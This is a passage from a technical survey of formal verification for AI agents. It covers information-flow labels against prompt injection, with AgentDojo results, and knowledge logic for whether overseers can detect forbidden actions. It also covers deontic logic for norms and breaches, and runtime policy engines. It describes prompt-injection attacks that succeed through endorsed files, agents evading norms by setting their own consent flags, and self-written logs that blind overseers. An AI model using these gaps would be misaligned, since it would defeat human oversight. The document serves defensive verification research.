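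Labels alone don't guarantee noninterference, because a secret can affect a run by causing it to skip a step. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks where an agent's data come from. A program sets a variable "rich" to true, then, through another variable, sets it to false if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never reaches the second assignment, so CaMeL leaves the label of "rich" public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. In LLMbda, a step that depends on a secret can't change a public conversation. This rule applies to each run separately and is stricter than the comparison between runs requires.

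Lean, a proof assistant, has checked the definitions and proofs. It has also checked that the interpreter, the program that executes LLMbda code and calls the language model, produces results with exactly the probabilities that the definitions give. The proofs do not cover the network call to the model's provider, which they treat as an unknown function.

Garby and colleagues assume that the probability of each reply depends only on the text of the current conversation, and that each reply is a fresh draw. They don't assume that the model is honest or that its code is well behaved. The proof would not apply if the provider's service remembered earlier conversations, because a secret from a conversation the program had cleared could then affect a later reply. The theorem also doesn't cover secrets the model memorized in training, because they have no label.

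The theorem also allows a program to run forever when a secret bit is 1, which reveals that bit to anyone who notices. It assumes that all data sources are inside the program, so developers have to connect outside tools and label their data correctly. A program may also relabel untrusted data as trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. They prove that endorsement can't expose secrets, but the protection against untrusted text no longer covers the endorsed data.

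Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Across three language models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the agent was asked to make a payment following instructions in a text file, the attacker had replaced the file, and the agent endorsed its contents. The benchmark is a weak test of the labels because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed actions that would never be in the plan the agent wrote before reading any untrusted data. CaMeL also resisted all but five of 622 attacks with its label checks switched off.

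The tests give more information about how enforcement affects task completion. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the LLMbda agent completed 75% of its tasks, while CaMeL completed 67% without its checks and 38% with them. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement lowered the LLMbda agent's success rate from 75% to 63%, because some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads in a file.

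## Requirements about what an agent or overseer knows

The formulas for noninterference compare runs without describing what the outsider can work out. A logic of knowledge can express this directly, as well as the opposite kind of requirement, for example that an overseer must find out when the agent does something forbidden.

### What "knows" means

*Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009) uses the standard model for such requirements, an interpreted system. Each party has a local state, which contains all the information it has, and a state of the whole system consists of one local state for each party. A party can't tell two reachable states apart if its local state is the same in both. The formula K_i p, "party i knows p", is true in a state if p is true in every reachable state that i can't tell apart from it.

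A party can never know something false, because the actual state is one of those it can't rule out. It also knows everything that follows from its local state and the design of the system, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion. Cohen and colleagues suggest reading K as "has the information to conclude that". An overseer whose log records a break-in therefore knows about it even if nobody opens the log, so proving that the overseer knows about a break-in shows only that it could find out.

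### An overseer who sees only a log

Suppose the example agent's last item is a document that it may publish only if a reviewer approves. We can model just the outcome, after the reviewer and the agent have both decided. This model has four starting states, each of which can only loop to itself.

| State | Reviewer approved | Agent | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | yes | published | "published" |
| p2 | no | published (forbidden) | "published" |
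| h1 | yes | held back | "held back" |
| h2 | no | held back | "held back" |

The agent doesn't see the reviewer's decision. The overseer and an outsider both read the log and see nothing else. All three parties therefore confuse p1 with p2, and h1 with h2. We want to check three requirements:

- Detection, AG(forbidden ⇒ K_overseer forbidden): whenever the agent has done something forbidden, the overseer knows it.
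- Approval, AG(published ⇒ K_agent approved): the agent publishes only if it knows it has approval.
- Secrecy, AG(¬K_outsider approved ∧ ¬K_outsider ¬approved): the outsider never learns what the reviewer decided.

Detection fails in p2 because the log would look the same in p1. Approval also fails in p2, since nobody can know that the reviewer approved when the reviewer didn't. Secrecy holds because each log entry is compatible with either decision.

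Developers could make p2 unreachable by adding a gate that prevents the publishing tool from running without approval. Or they could leave the agent unchanged and have the log record the reviewer's decision.

| Requirement | Original system | With the gate | With the fuller log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | false | true | true |
| Approval | false | true | false |
| Secrecy | true | false | false |

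The gate makes detection true because nothing forbidden can happen. It also breaks secrecy, because anyone who reads "published" can conclude that the reviewer approved. The fuller log breaks secrecy only because the outsider reads the same log as the overseer. If the outsider sees only whether the document appears, they still can't distinguish the cases they couldn't distinguish before, and secrecy is true.

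The result for approval with the gate is weaker than it looks, because the agent still hasn't seen the reviewer's decision and knows about the approval only from the fact that it is publishing. Whenever a party notices its own action, "it publishes only if it knows it has approval" is equivalent to "it publishes only with approval". An agent that submits every document and relies on the gate to block the unapproved ones meets both requirements. To require that the agent have evidence beforehand, a specifier can write AG(K_agent approved ∨ AX ¬published), which requires the agent to know about the approval in the state before it publishes.

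Overseers also often learn of a forbidden action only some time after it happens. If "forbidden" stays true once the agent has done something forbidden, AG(forbidden ⇒ AF≤k K_overseer forbidden) requires the overseer to find out within k steps.

### Why knowledge carries over

K is a universal quantifier, but over states that look alike rather than over runs. Ordinary simulation doesn't constrain which states look alike, so Cohen and colleagues add a fourth condition to the three that define it:

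4. whenever a party can't tell s from t, and s′ is a partner of s, the party can't tell s′ from some partner of t.

The abstraction then keeps every confusion of the real system and may add others. Suppose K_i f is true at s′, and take any state t that party i can't tell from its partner s. By condition 4, t has a partner t′ that i can't tell from s′. So f is true at t′, and by the induction used for the other operators it is true at t. This works for every such t, so K_i f is true at s. ∎

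The theorem covers universal formulas with K added, and ¬ may still appear only in front of labels. Detection and approval qualify.

A verifier can easily violate condition 4 by accident. The model contains the reviewer's decision as a variable, so if the verifier lets the overseer see every variable, detection comes out true even for a system whose log doesn't record the decision. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by grouping each party's local states separately and then combining the groups. A party with the same local state in s and t then has the same group in both, so condition 4 holds automatically, and checking K requires no extra work in building the abstraction.

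For a language-model agent, the verifier can assume the model might do anything and still certify detection if software outside the model's control writes the log. If the agent writes its own log, the abstraction has to allow any entry after any action, so the overseer learns nothing from the entries.

The abstraction can produce false alarms. Suppose the real system has the gate but the verifier leaves it out, so the model is the original four-state system. Detection and approval are then false of the model, although they are true of the real system. In general, a counterexample to a requirement with K consists of a run to the state where the party should know and a second run to a state the party can't distinguish from it. To confirm the alarm, the verifier has to find both runs in the real system and check that the party can't tell their end states apart there. *Verification of agent knowledge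 in dynamic access control policies* applies abstraction and refinement of this kind to what parties know under access rules, though only for safety properties.

### Why ignorance does not

In the same example, secrecy holds in the four-state model but fails in the real system with the gate. The outsider is ignorant in the model because the model can reach p2, which the real system never reaches. As in the refinement paradox, an abstraction can add the behavior that hides the secret. To certify ignorance, a verifier would have to prove that the real system can reach a state that looks the same to the outsider but has a different secret.

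*Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2015) uses a strict rule for knowledge so that both "true" and "false" carry over from the abstraction to the real system. K p, which means that a party knows p, is false only where p itself is false. If p is true but the party seems unable to tell, K p is undefined. The method can therefore certify that an overseer knows something, but it can never certify that an outsider doesn't know a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a reviewer approved. That secrecy requirement needs both ¬K approved and ¬K ¬approved to be true. The first is true only where the reviewer didn't approve, and the second only where the reviewer did, so no state satisfies both.

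Secrecy also depends on what people in the model can reveal. Jamroga and colleagues describe a voter who can prove how she voted, for instance with a photo of her ballot, and a coercer who can punish her. The coercer can ensure that she is punished unless he learns that she voted as instructed, so refusing to show the photo doesn't protect her. A verifier whose model omits the step of handing over the proof would find that the coercer never learns her vote, and would miss the problem.

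### How large the verified systems are

Cohen and colleagues' main example is a card game. Two players, A and B, get nine cards each from a deck of ten red and ten black cards. In each round the higher card wins, and every red card beats every black one. The requirement is that if B holds only red cards, she knows that she will win and that A knows it too. This is true because A then has at least eight black cards. That leaves at most two for B, so A can conclude that B has at least seven red cards. At most one of those can meet a red card of A's, so A knows that B will win at least six of the nine rounds.

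The game has about 3·10¹⁸ reachable states, too many for a model checker. The abstraction keeps the cards' colors and the score but drops the cards' numbers and the players' memory of past moves. In the abstraction, either player may win a round when two cards of the same color meet. The requirement holds for the roughly 5 million states that remain, so it holds for the game.

The formula "if B holds only red cards, she eventually knows that she has won" also fails on the same abstraction. It is true in the real game, where B remembers every round. In the abstraction, B's local state is only her hand, which is empty at the end of every game. So although she knows at the start that she will win, she doesn't know at the end that she has won.

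The other example is a protocol that sends a value over an unreliable line and repeats it until an acknowledgment arrives. After the acknowledgment, the sender should know that the receiver knows the value. To check this for some value v, the verifier groups all other values as "not v", which leaves a protocol that sends a single bit. One small check then covers every set of possible values, however large. The verifier can't group v with the other values, because the requirement refers to the value.

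Lomuscio and Michaliszyn use a 32-bit version of this protocol with about 10¹⁹ states. Four abstract states are enough to settle the requirement that the sender and the channel may be able to bring it about that the receiver knows a particular bit. For the requirement that they may be able to get the whole message delivered, the refined abstraction has only about 4 billion fewer states than the full model. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn report that no smaller abstraction would settle it.

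Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications* describes MCMAS-PA, a later tool that can handle infinitely many states. It takes programs with unbounded whole numbers and automatically groups their states by the conditions that appear in the program and the requirement. In one test, an agent sends another a list of numbers, and the requirement is that whenever the receiver is done, it knows that the sender is done. With 20 numbers, the abstraction had 4,192,256 states and took 98 minutes to build and under four seconds to check. The tool couldn't show that the transmission ever ends, because grouping all positive numbers together turns the countdown into a loop.

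### What memory costs

So far, a party has known only what follows from its present local state, so an overseer who sees only the example agent's current status doesn't know when the agent is on the remote host. An overseer who remembers every status since the start does know, because the agent works on its own machine for at most two states, and in r this overseer has seen "working" three times in a row. The overseer needs a record of every step, because a log of only status changes would show "working, done" for both local and remote work.

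When an agent has memory, K ranges over histories instead of states. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the usual definition, under which two histories look the same to an agent if they have the same length and look the same to it at every position. Uniform strategies in ATL depend on the same comparison when players have memory.

Memory never makes it harder for a party to tell situations apart. If an overseer without memory knows that the agent did something forbidden, an overseer with memory knows it too, so verifiers can prove detection without modelling memory. They can't do the same for secrecy, because an outsider who keeps records may learn what the current state alone doesn't reveal. A proof of secrecy has to assume that the outsider remembers everything it has observed.

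That takes a lot of computation, because even a system with few states has infinitely many histories. For a single party, the verifier can track the set of states the party considers possible. With 20 states there are about a million such sets, and the number doubles with each further state. For "A knows that B knows", the verifier needs sets of those sets, so each level of nesting can add another exponential. *Logic Column 19* (2007), a survey, credits van der Meyden and Shilov with the first analysis of this computational complexity. The problem becomes undecidable when requirements also involve strategies, so Lomuscio and Michaliszyn consider only parties without memory, which keeps their check within polynomial time.

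A verifier can also put a limited memory into the local state, as Cohen and colleagues did in the card game, where each player's local state includes the moves so far. This needs no new theory, but it multiplies the number of states.

### Checking beliefs instead

K describes what an ideal reasoner could conclude, which may differ from what the agent has concluded. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check what the agent believes. Their agents are programs that have an explicit list of beliefs, goals and plans and that direct a separate control system, for example on a satellite. They argue that the crucial thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They therefore check G B_agent ¬bad instead of G ¬bad.

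They paraphrase this formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is weaker. An agent with no opinion about whether something bad is happening satisfies the paraphrase, G ¬B_agent bad, but not the formula.

These requirements are checkable because B_agent p is true exactly when p follows from the beliefs stored in the program. The model checker can check this in a single state, without comparing it with other states, so B behaves like an ordinary label. An abstraction that keeps the label can therefore certify ¬B as easily as B, whereas it cannot certify ¬K as easily as K. Dennis and colleagues' tool runs the agent's actual program and explores all its executions. It replaces the outside world with every combination of inputs that the program could receive, which over-approximates the world.

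One of their examples is a robot that searches a nine-square grid for a person trapped under rubble. They proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

A robot with a broken sensor can meet both requirements and leave the person behind. Its beliefs about its own position can also be wrong, because the program adds the belief "I am at this square" just before it sends the command to move there. If the motors jam, the robot comes to believe it has visited the whole grid without having moved. To prove that the robot finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the same square, that it is where it believes it is, and that the person doesn't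 move. Without the last assumption the proof fails, since the robot and the person might keep missing each other. Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world.

A proof about K also needs assumptions, though different ones. The gated agent knows it has approval only if the real gate works as modeled. If someone can forge an approval and the model omits this possibility, the verifier will certify knowledge that the agent does not have.

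A language model has no list of beliefs for a model checker to read. Developers can keep such a list in the surrounding software, for instance as a flag that the software sets when an approval arrives, and then require AG(published ⇒ flag). An ordinary over-approximation can certify this requirement, but the requirement doesn't rule out the flag being set without a real approval. That depends on how the software checks where an approval comes from.

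## Requirements about what an agent ought to do or may do

The publishing gate makes it impossible for the agent to publish without approval, but many rules have no such gate. Suppose the agent must not send customer data to outsiders, but nothing in its software stops it from doing so. If it breaks the rule, the rule still applies. The agent must not send any more data, and it may also have a new duty, such as reporting what it did.

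The formula G ¬sent, where "sent" is true in a state if the agent has just sent customer data, captures neither point. It describes a whole run, so the first breach makes it false whatever the agent does next. It is false both for an agent that sends one file and stops and for one that sends a file every hour.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that norms differ from other constraints because somebody can violate a norm without creating an inconsistency, and the law often lets them make up for it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, make a related point about the logic of necessity, in which "necessarily p" implies p. If we read "necessarily" as "obligatorily", it follows that everybody does what they ought to do. A breach then contradicts the obligation, and anything follows from a contradiction, so we can't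 use this logic to work out what an agent should do after a breach.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes its best-known system, standard deontic logic. O p means that it ought to be that p. Permission, P p, is short for ¬O ¬p, and p is forbidden if O ¬p. The system adds three principles to ordinary logic:

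- O(p ⇒ q) ⇒ (O p ⇒ O q): if a conditional is obligatory and so is its "if" part, its "then" part is obligatory too.
- O p ⇒ ¬O ¬p: obligations never contradict each other. An equivalent form is O p ⇒ P p.
- If p is a theorem, so is O p.

Every situation has at least one ideal alternative, in which all the obligations of that situation are met. O p (p is obligatory) is true if p holds in all the ideal alternatives, and P p (p is permitted) is true if p holds in at least one. The actual situation need not be ideal, so O p can be true while p is false, as when a rule is broken.

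*PolicyKG* (2026) describes software that adopts these axioms and uses a language model to translate an institution's written policies into formulas. For example, "Students must register before classes begin" becomes "for every x, if x is a student, it is obligatory that x registers before classes."

### Chisholm's puzzle

The trouble starts with rules about what to do after a breach, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations. Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963:

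1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Sentences 1 and 4 become O go and ¬go. For each of the other two, O can cover the whole conditional or only its second half.

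| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(go ⇒ tell) | ¬go ⇒ O ¬tell | 1 and 2 give O tell, while 3 and 4 give O ¬tell |
| O(go ⇒ tell) | O(¬go ⇒ ¬tell) | 3 follows from 1 |
| go ⇒ O tell | ¬go ⇒ O ¬tell | 2 follows from 4 |

In the second row, Jones goes in every ideal alternative, so any claim of the form "if he doesn't go, …" is trivially true there. In the third row, an "if … then" claim with a false condition counts as true. The remaining combination has both faults.

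James Forrester's gentle murderer paradox (1984) arises without sentence 2. You ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Suppose you kill. Then you ought to kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, and in standard deontic logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so you ought to kill.

One remedy is a separate operator for conditional obligation, O(q | p), which is true if q holds in the best of the alternatives in which p holds. Chisholm's sentences are then consistent and independent, but from "he ought not to tell them, given that he doesn't go" and "he doesn't go" we can no longer conclude that he ought not to tell them. Some logicians allow this inference only once it is settled that he won't go.

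Another remedy is to record time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses the example of a promise to help a friend on Friday. Until it is settled that you will break the promise, you ought to keep it and not apologize. After that, you ought to apologize. Without time, standard deontic logic implies that you ought both to keep your promise and to apologize for not keeping it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

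Time doesn't help with the gentle murderer, because the killing and its gentleness happen together.

### Labels for breaches

Transition systems already record time, but they have no built-in way to mark something as wrong. A label can do this. Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if not p, a violation has occurred", which turns the obligation operator O into an ordinary claim about a label. A specifier can use several labels to grade breaches, for example by giving a gentle killing one label and a cruel killing two.

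Take the norm "do not send customer data; if you do, report it in the next step". We extend the example agent so that it can also step from w1 to s:

| State | Situation | Label for the norm | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | has just sent customer data | sent | p, u |
| p | has just reported it | report | d |
| u | has gone on without reporting it | unreported | d |

(To keep the example short, the user can't switch the agent off in s. Otherwise the duty would need an "or off", like AF (done ∨ off).)

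Every run now falls into exactly one of three classes:

| Class | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G ¬sent | w2 w1 d d … |
| Broken but repaired | F sent ∧ G(sent ⇒ X report) | w2 w1 s p d … |
| Violating | F(sent ∧ X ¬report) | w2 w1 s u d … |

The verifier should check the prohibition and the duty to report separately. G ¬sent implies G(sent ⇒ X report), so the conjunction of the two is equivalent to the prohibition alone, just as sentence 3 added nothing in the second row of Chisholm's table. Separate checks distinguish an agent that sometimes sends data but always reports it from one that sometimes sends data without reporting it.

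The label "unreported" requires the model to record for one step that a report is due. With a deadline of ten steps, the model has to count the steps, and one report may seem to cover two breaches. If the agent sends files at steps 1 and 3, and at step 5 reports only the first breach, G(sent ⇒ F≤10 report) is still true. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) distinguishes violations of the same norm by when they occurred.

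The three classes follow *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016), a reply to Governatori. Governatori's example is an imaginary privacy act with three rules. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order. Destroying illegally collected information before looking at it excuses the collection. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. In the example, a company without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information unread. Collecting the personal information is excused, but it was never permitted, so collecting the medical information is still a violation. Governatori translated the act into linear temporal logic with an extra operator for compensation, and the company's run satisfied every formula.

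Alechina and colleagues trace the failure to translating "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They write one LTL formula for each of the three classes, and these formulas classify the company's run as violating, which shows that temporal logic can classify the runs correctly. However, they had to work out by hand that permission for medical information depends on the court order, and their formulas contain only the result. If the act changes, somebody has to redo that reasoning.

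### What an abstraction can certify about norms

AG ¬sent and AG(sent ⇒ AX report) are universal, so an over-approximation can certify them if it counts a group as a breach whenever any member is one, as with "forbidden". For example, it must count a group of p and u as "unreported".

With a language model, nobody can tell in advance which messages will contain customer data, so the verifier has to label every outgoing message "sent", as if it contained some. The prohibition AG ¬sent is then false for any agent that can write to outsiders. The duty to report, AG(sent ⇒ AX report), is easier to certify, because it is true whatever the model writes if the surrounding software reports every outgoing message in the next step. However, somebody then has to find the few reports that matter.

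Labelling too many states as violations can make a false requirement appear true. *Specifying Robustness* (McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues, 2013) defines RoCTL*, a version of CTL* in which O f means that f is true on every run with no failure after the present state. A failure is a step into a state with a violation label. Suppose the requirement is O F report, and the real agent can idle forever without breaking any rule or reporting anything, so the requirement is false of it. If the verifier groups the idle state with a forbidden one and labels the group a violation, the idling run counts as a failure in the abstraction. O does not cover that run, so the requirement may be true of the abstraction. For this reading of "ought", a group may have the violation label only if all its members do.

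RoCTL* also has an operator, "robustly", for claims that remain true if one more failure occurs. This allows a version of Chisholm's puzzle without the contradiction, in which you must help your neighbor and, robustly, you must warn them if and only if you won't help. The second obligation adds to the first because it also covers runs with a failure. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues prove that every RoCTL* formula has an equivalent in CTL*, so ordinary model checkers can check it. The translation can be extremely long, since each "robustly" nested inside another may add an exponential to its length.

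### What "may" can mean

Permissions behave differently from prohibitions and duties. "The agent may always decline a task" has at least two reasonable readings, where "breach" marks any state that violates a norm:

| Reading | Formula | Can an over-approximation certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declining is never a breach | AG(declined ⇒ ¬breach) | yes |
| The agent can always decline without a breach | AG EX(declined ∧ ¬breach) | no |

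The first reading is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong permissibility, under which doing the permitted thing always leads to an acceptable state. It guarantees that the agent won't be at fault for declining, but it also holds when the agent has no way to decline. The second reading matches the permission operator P in standard deontic logic, which requires at least one ideal alternative. It is existential, so the verifier can certify it only with must steps.

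### Obligations that follow from choices

Labels require someone to decide in advance which states are breaches. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead use John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, a logic in which an agent's obligations follow from its choices and the value of their results.

At each moment the agent chooses an action, and each action leaves some runs possible. Every run has a numerical value. One action strictly dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, all its possible runs are at least as good as all the other's, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action leaves possible only runs on which A is true.

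Horty's logic separates what ought to be from what the agent ought to do. In his example, a gambler with $5 can keep it or bet it, and betting leaves him with either $10 or nothing. The best outcome requires betting, so in standard deontic logic it ought to be that he bets. But neither action dominates the other, so in Horty's logic he has no obligation to bet or to refrain.

The logic also determines what an agent ought to do after it breaches an obligation, without a separate rule. For example, a car behind a slower one can stay in its lane or risk a head-on collision by passing in the opposite lane. Staying is better, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best runs from there are those where it returns to its lane, so it now ought to return. A drawback is that anything true of all the optimal runs becomes an obligation, even something irrelevant, such as the motor using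 a certain amount of energy.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division that should prevent all accidents if every car follows them. They formalized four of the six rules, leaving out two which they considered too vague, and found several problems in the process.

"Do not hit someone from behind" is impossible to obey once a collision is unavoidable. They therefore weaken it to "do not deliberately hit someone from behind". In this logic, an agent deliberately brings about a result if its action guarantees the result and the result was avoidable. An agent can't break the new rule when a collision is unavoidable, but the rule seems too weak in other cases. A car that drives far too close to the car in front complies as long as at least one possible run has no collision.

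"Right-of-way is given, not taken" was first written as a rule that no car may proceed unless all the others have given way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, this rule implies that it ought to make all the others give way, which it can't control. The rule also allows a standstill in which nobody ever gets the right of way. Two rules replaced it, one that forbids proceeding without the right of way and one that obliges the cars as a group to give the right of way to somebody.

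The most serious objection concerns accidents between other cars, for which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety doesn't hold a car responsible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalize this as permission not to refrain from facilitating such an accident. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so the rules allow a car to facilitate accidents between others. But the formula applies only when the car's action guarantees the accident. In their example, a sudden lane change startles another driver, who might have reacted well. The lane change therefore doesn't guarantee an accident, and the derivation doesn't quite cover the case that motivates it.

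### Checking an obligation

To check whether an agent has an obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model it as a transition system with named actions and a weight on every step. The weights along a run determine its value. For instance, if each weight is the time left before a collision, the value can be the smallest weight on the run. The method has three steps:

1. For each action available at the start, compute the lowest and highest value of any run that begins with it.
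2. Discard every action whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
3. For each remaining action, use an ordinary CTL* model checker to test whether A is true on every run that begins with it.

If all the remaining actions pass, the agent ought to see to it that A. The result doesn't show that the agent will do so. It is meant to check whether the designers have given the system the right obligations before engineers build a controller to meet them. The model also assigns each run a single value that all agents share, which suits cars with the shared goal of avoiding collisions better than it suits an agent with goals of its own.

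Some of these results carry over from an abstraction. Suppose the abstraction has exactly the agent's real starting actions and, for each one, all the real runs with their values and possibly extra runs. The extra runs can only widen the range of values in step 1, so any action discarded in the abstraction is also not optimal in reality, and every really optimal action gets tested in step 3. If A is a requirement on single runs, a "yes" is sound. The weakened rule about collisions isn't a requirement on single runs, because one run without a collision is enough to satisfy it.

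Dominance gives little guidance when the agent doesn't know the facts. In the miners' puzzle, ten miners are in one of two shafts and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. No action dominates another, so dominance doesn't oblige the agent to choose any of them. If each shaft is equally likely, the expected number saved is five for blocking either shaft and nine for blocking neither, which favors blocking neither. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) builds a logic in which an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected value, and applies it to the puzzle. To check such an obligation, a verifier needs probabilities as well as values.

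### Norms for language-model and learning agents

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that checks each tool call and each message to another agent against a policy. The check runs outside the language model and takes under ten milliseconds. AgenticRei denies anything the policy doesn't explicitly permit.

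A permission can come with a duty. For example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of information security. A policy can also waive a duty in stated circumstances. For example, a payments agent must report transactions above a legal threshold, except those of exempt customers.

AgenticRei blocks forbidden actions whatever the model attempts, so a verifier can certify the prohibitions with an over-approximation, provided that every action passes through the check. For duties, the software reliably records that a duty exists and raises an alarm if its deadline passes, but the agent has to perform it. A verifier that assumes the model might do anything can therefore certify that a missed notification triggers an alarm, but not that the notification happens. For the customer-data norm, having the software file the report itself avoids this problem.

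Other researchers train agents to follow norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses a supervisor that weighs arguments from several stakeholders to decide whether a norm applies in the current situation. The learning agent then receives a penalty for violations. The thesis also studies norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as other agents exploit flaws in their reward. Its test cases distinguish situations where the agent makes a norm stop applying from those where something outside the agent does.

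The same thing could happen to the customer-data norm if it had the exception "unless the customer has consented". An agent that sets the consent flag itself before sending the data never violates the norm, and AG(sent ⇒ consent) is true of it. The specifier should therefore also require that only the customer can set the flag.

### When norms conflict

Suppose the agent must never send customer data and must answer a regulator's request in the next step. If the regulator asks for customer data, every next step breaks a rule. The second principle of standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts. Dropping that principle isn't enough, because no alternative satisfies both obligations, which leaves no ideal alternatives. Every statement is then trivially true in all ideal alternatives, so everything becomes obligatory.

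*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) deals with AOPL, a policy language that doesn't treat "not permitted to do it" as equivalent to "obliged not to do it". An AOPL policy can oblige an agent to do something it has no permission to do. Joshi and colleagues mention an extension in which the agent weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the value of its goal, and may deliberately break the rule when the stakes are high.

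If states that violate a rule are labelled breach, the requirement that the agent can always comply is AG EX ¬breach. The EX part is also existential, so the verifier has to use must steps or check the rules themselves for conflicts.

Once somebody has decided which rule takes priority, the specifier can write that decision into the formulas by adding the negation of the stronger rule's condition to the weaker rule, as Governatori describes. If the regulator's request takes priority, the prohibition becomes G(¬request ⇒ X ¬sent). A prohibition with an exception is still universal, so the exception doesn't make it harder to certify.

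Policy engines settle conflicts between rules differently. According to Joshi and colleagues, a prohibition always overrides a permission in Cedar, while in Open Policy Agent the result depends on the order in which policies are loaded. In AgenticRei, the policy specifies which rule takes priority. For example, a company can forbid the export of regulated data but give higher priority to a rule that permits it for agents with a credential from the compliance authority. A higher authority can control the ranking itself, so raising the limit on payments that an agent makes alone becomes a recorded policy change rather than an unnoticed adjustment. Letting a lower authority add rules without overriding those above it is still an open problem.

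The prototype only simulates credential checks. A proof that the agent never exports data without permission therefore depends on two further requirements: that only the compliance authority can issue the credential, and that the agent can't change the ranking.

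## Requirements that hold for the wrong reason

The formula AG(command ⇒ AX off) requires the agent to be off one step after every shutdown command. It is vacuously true in the original seven-state model of the example agent, even at r and e, because the model represents the user's switch as a direct step to o and has no state in which a command has just arrived. AG(command ⇒ AX forbidden) is true in the same model for the same reason.

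With seven states we can notice this by looking. For a large model, the verifier needs a test that a program can run.

### Detecting a vacuous pass

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM published such a test in 1997. A formula that is true of a model is vacuous in one of its parts if it stays true whatever formula replaces that part. On the seven-state model, AG(command ⇒ AX off) is vacuous in "AX off".

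Nobody can try every formula as a replacement, but if the part occurs only once, a single replacement is enough. Making "AX off" true in more states can't turn the whole formula from true to false, so if the formula is true with "false" in that place, it is true with anything there. The replacement gives AG(command ⇒ false), which is equivalent to AG ¬command.

Replacing the part to the left of an arrow with "true" makes a requirement hardest to meet. In AG(command → AX off), replacing "command" with "true" gives AG AX off. An agent that always shuts down after its first step meets both formulas, so meeting the original is no evidence that it responds to commands. If a part occurs several times, the verifier can replace one occurrence at a time.

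When the requirement holds but the replaced formula fails, the counterexample is a run that meets the requirement in a situation where the requirement matters. Beer and colleagues call such a run an interesting witness. Suppose the developers add a console to the example agent, with a new state c, labelled "command", in which a command has just arrived. There are steps to c from w2 and w1, and the only step from c leads to o. AG(command ⇒ AX off) is true of this agent and AG ¬command is false, with the counterexample w2 c o o o …. A person can read this witness and judge whether it shows the situation they had in mind. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi (2003) extended the detection of vacuity and the search for witnesses to all of CTL*.

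Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that verifiers in other published studies didn't consider every vacuous pass a problem, and that under some definitions of vacuity a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. The paper focuses on antecedent failure, where the "if" part of a formula never comes true.

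Antecedent failure can be harmless. A rule about what to do after a breach, such as AG(sent ⇒ AX report), passes vacuously if the agent never sends customer data, which is what the developers want. But this result gives them no evidence that the reporting works. To test the reporting, they can make a copy of the model without whatever prevents the breach and check the rule on that copy.

### Why an abstraction cannot show that a pass is meaningful

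An over-approximation can prove that a pass is vacuous by certifying "no command ever arrives", written AG ¬command, because that property is universal. But it can't prove that a pass is meaningful, since "a command can arrive", written EF command, is existential. The same limit applies to EF request, which Grumberg lists as a "sanity check" to run alongside the real requirements.

In a second version of the agent with a console, the console accepts commands only in a maintenance mode, a new working state m whose only step leads to c. Nobody has enabled this mode, so no step leads into m. The states w1 and w2 have no steps to c.

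| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps behind W→C | w2→c, w1→c | m→c |
| Real steps behind C→O | c→o | c→o |
| AG(command ⇒ AX off) | true | true |
| Can a command arrive? | yes | no |

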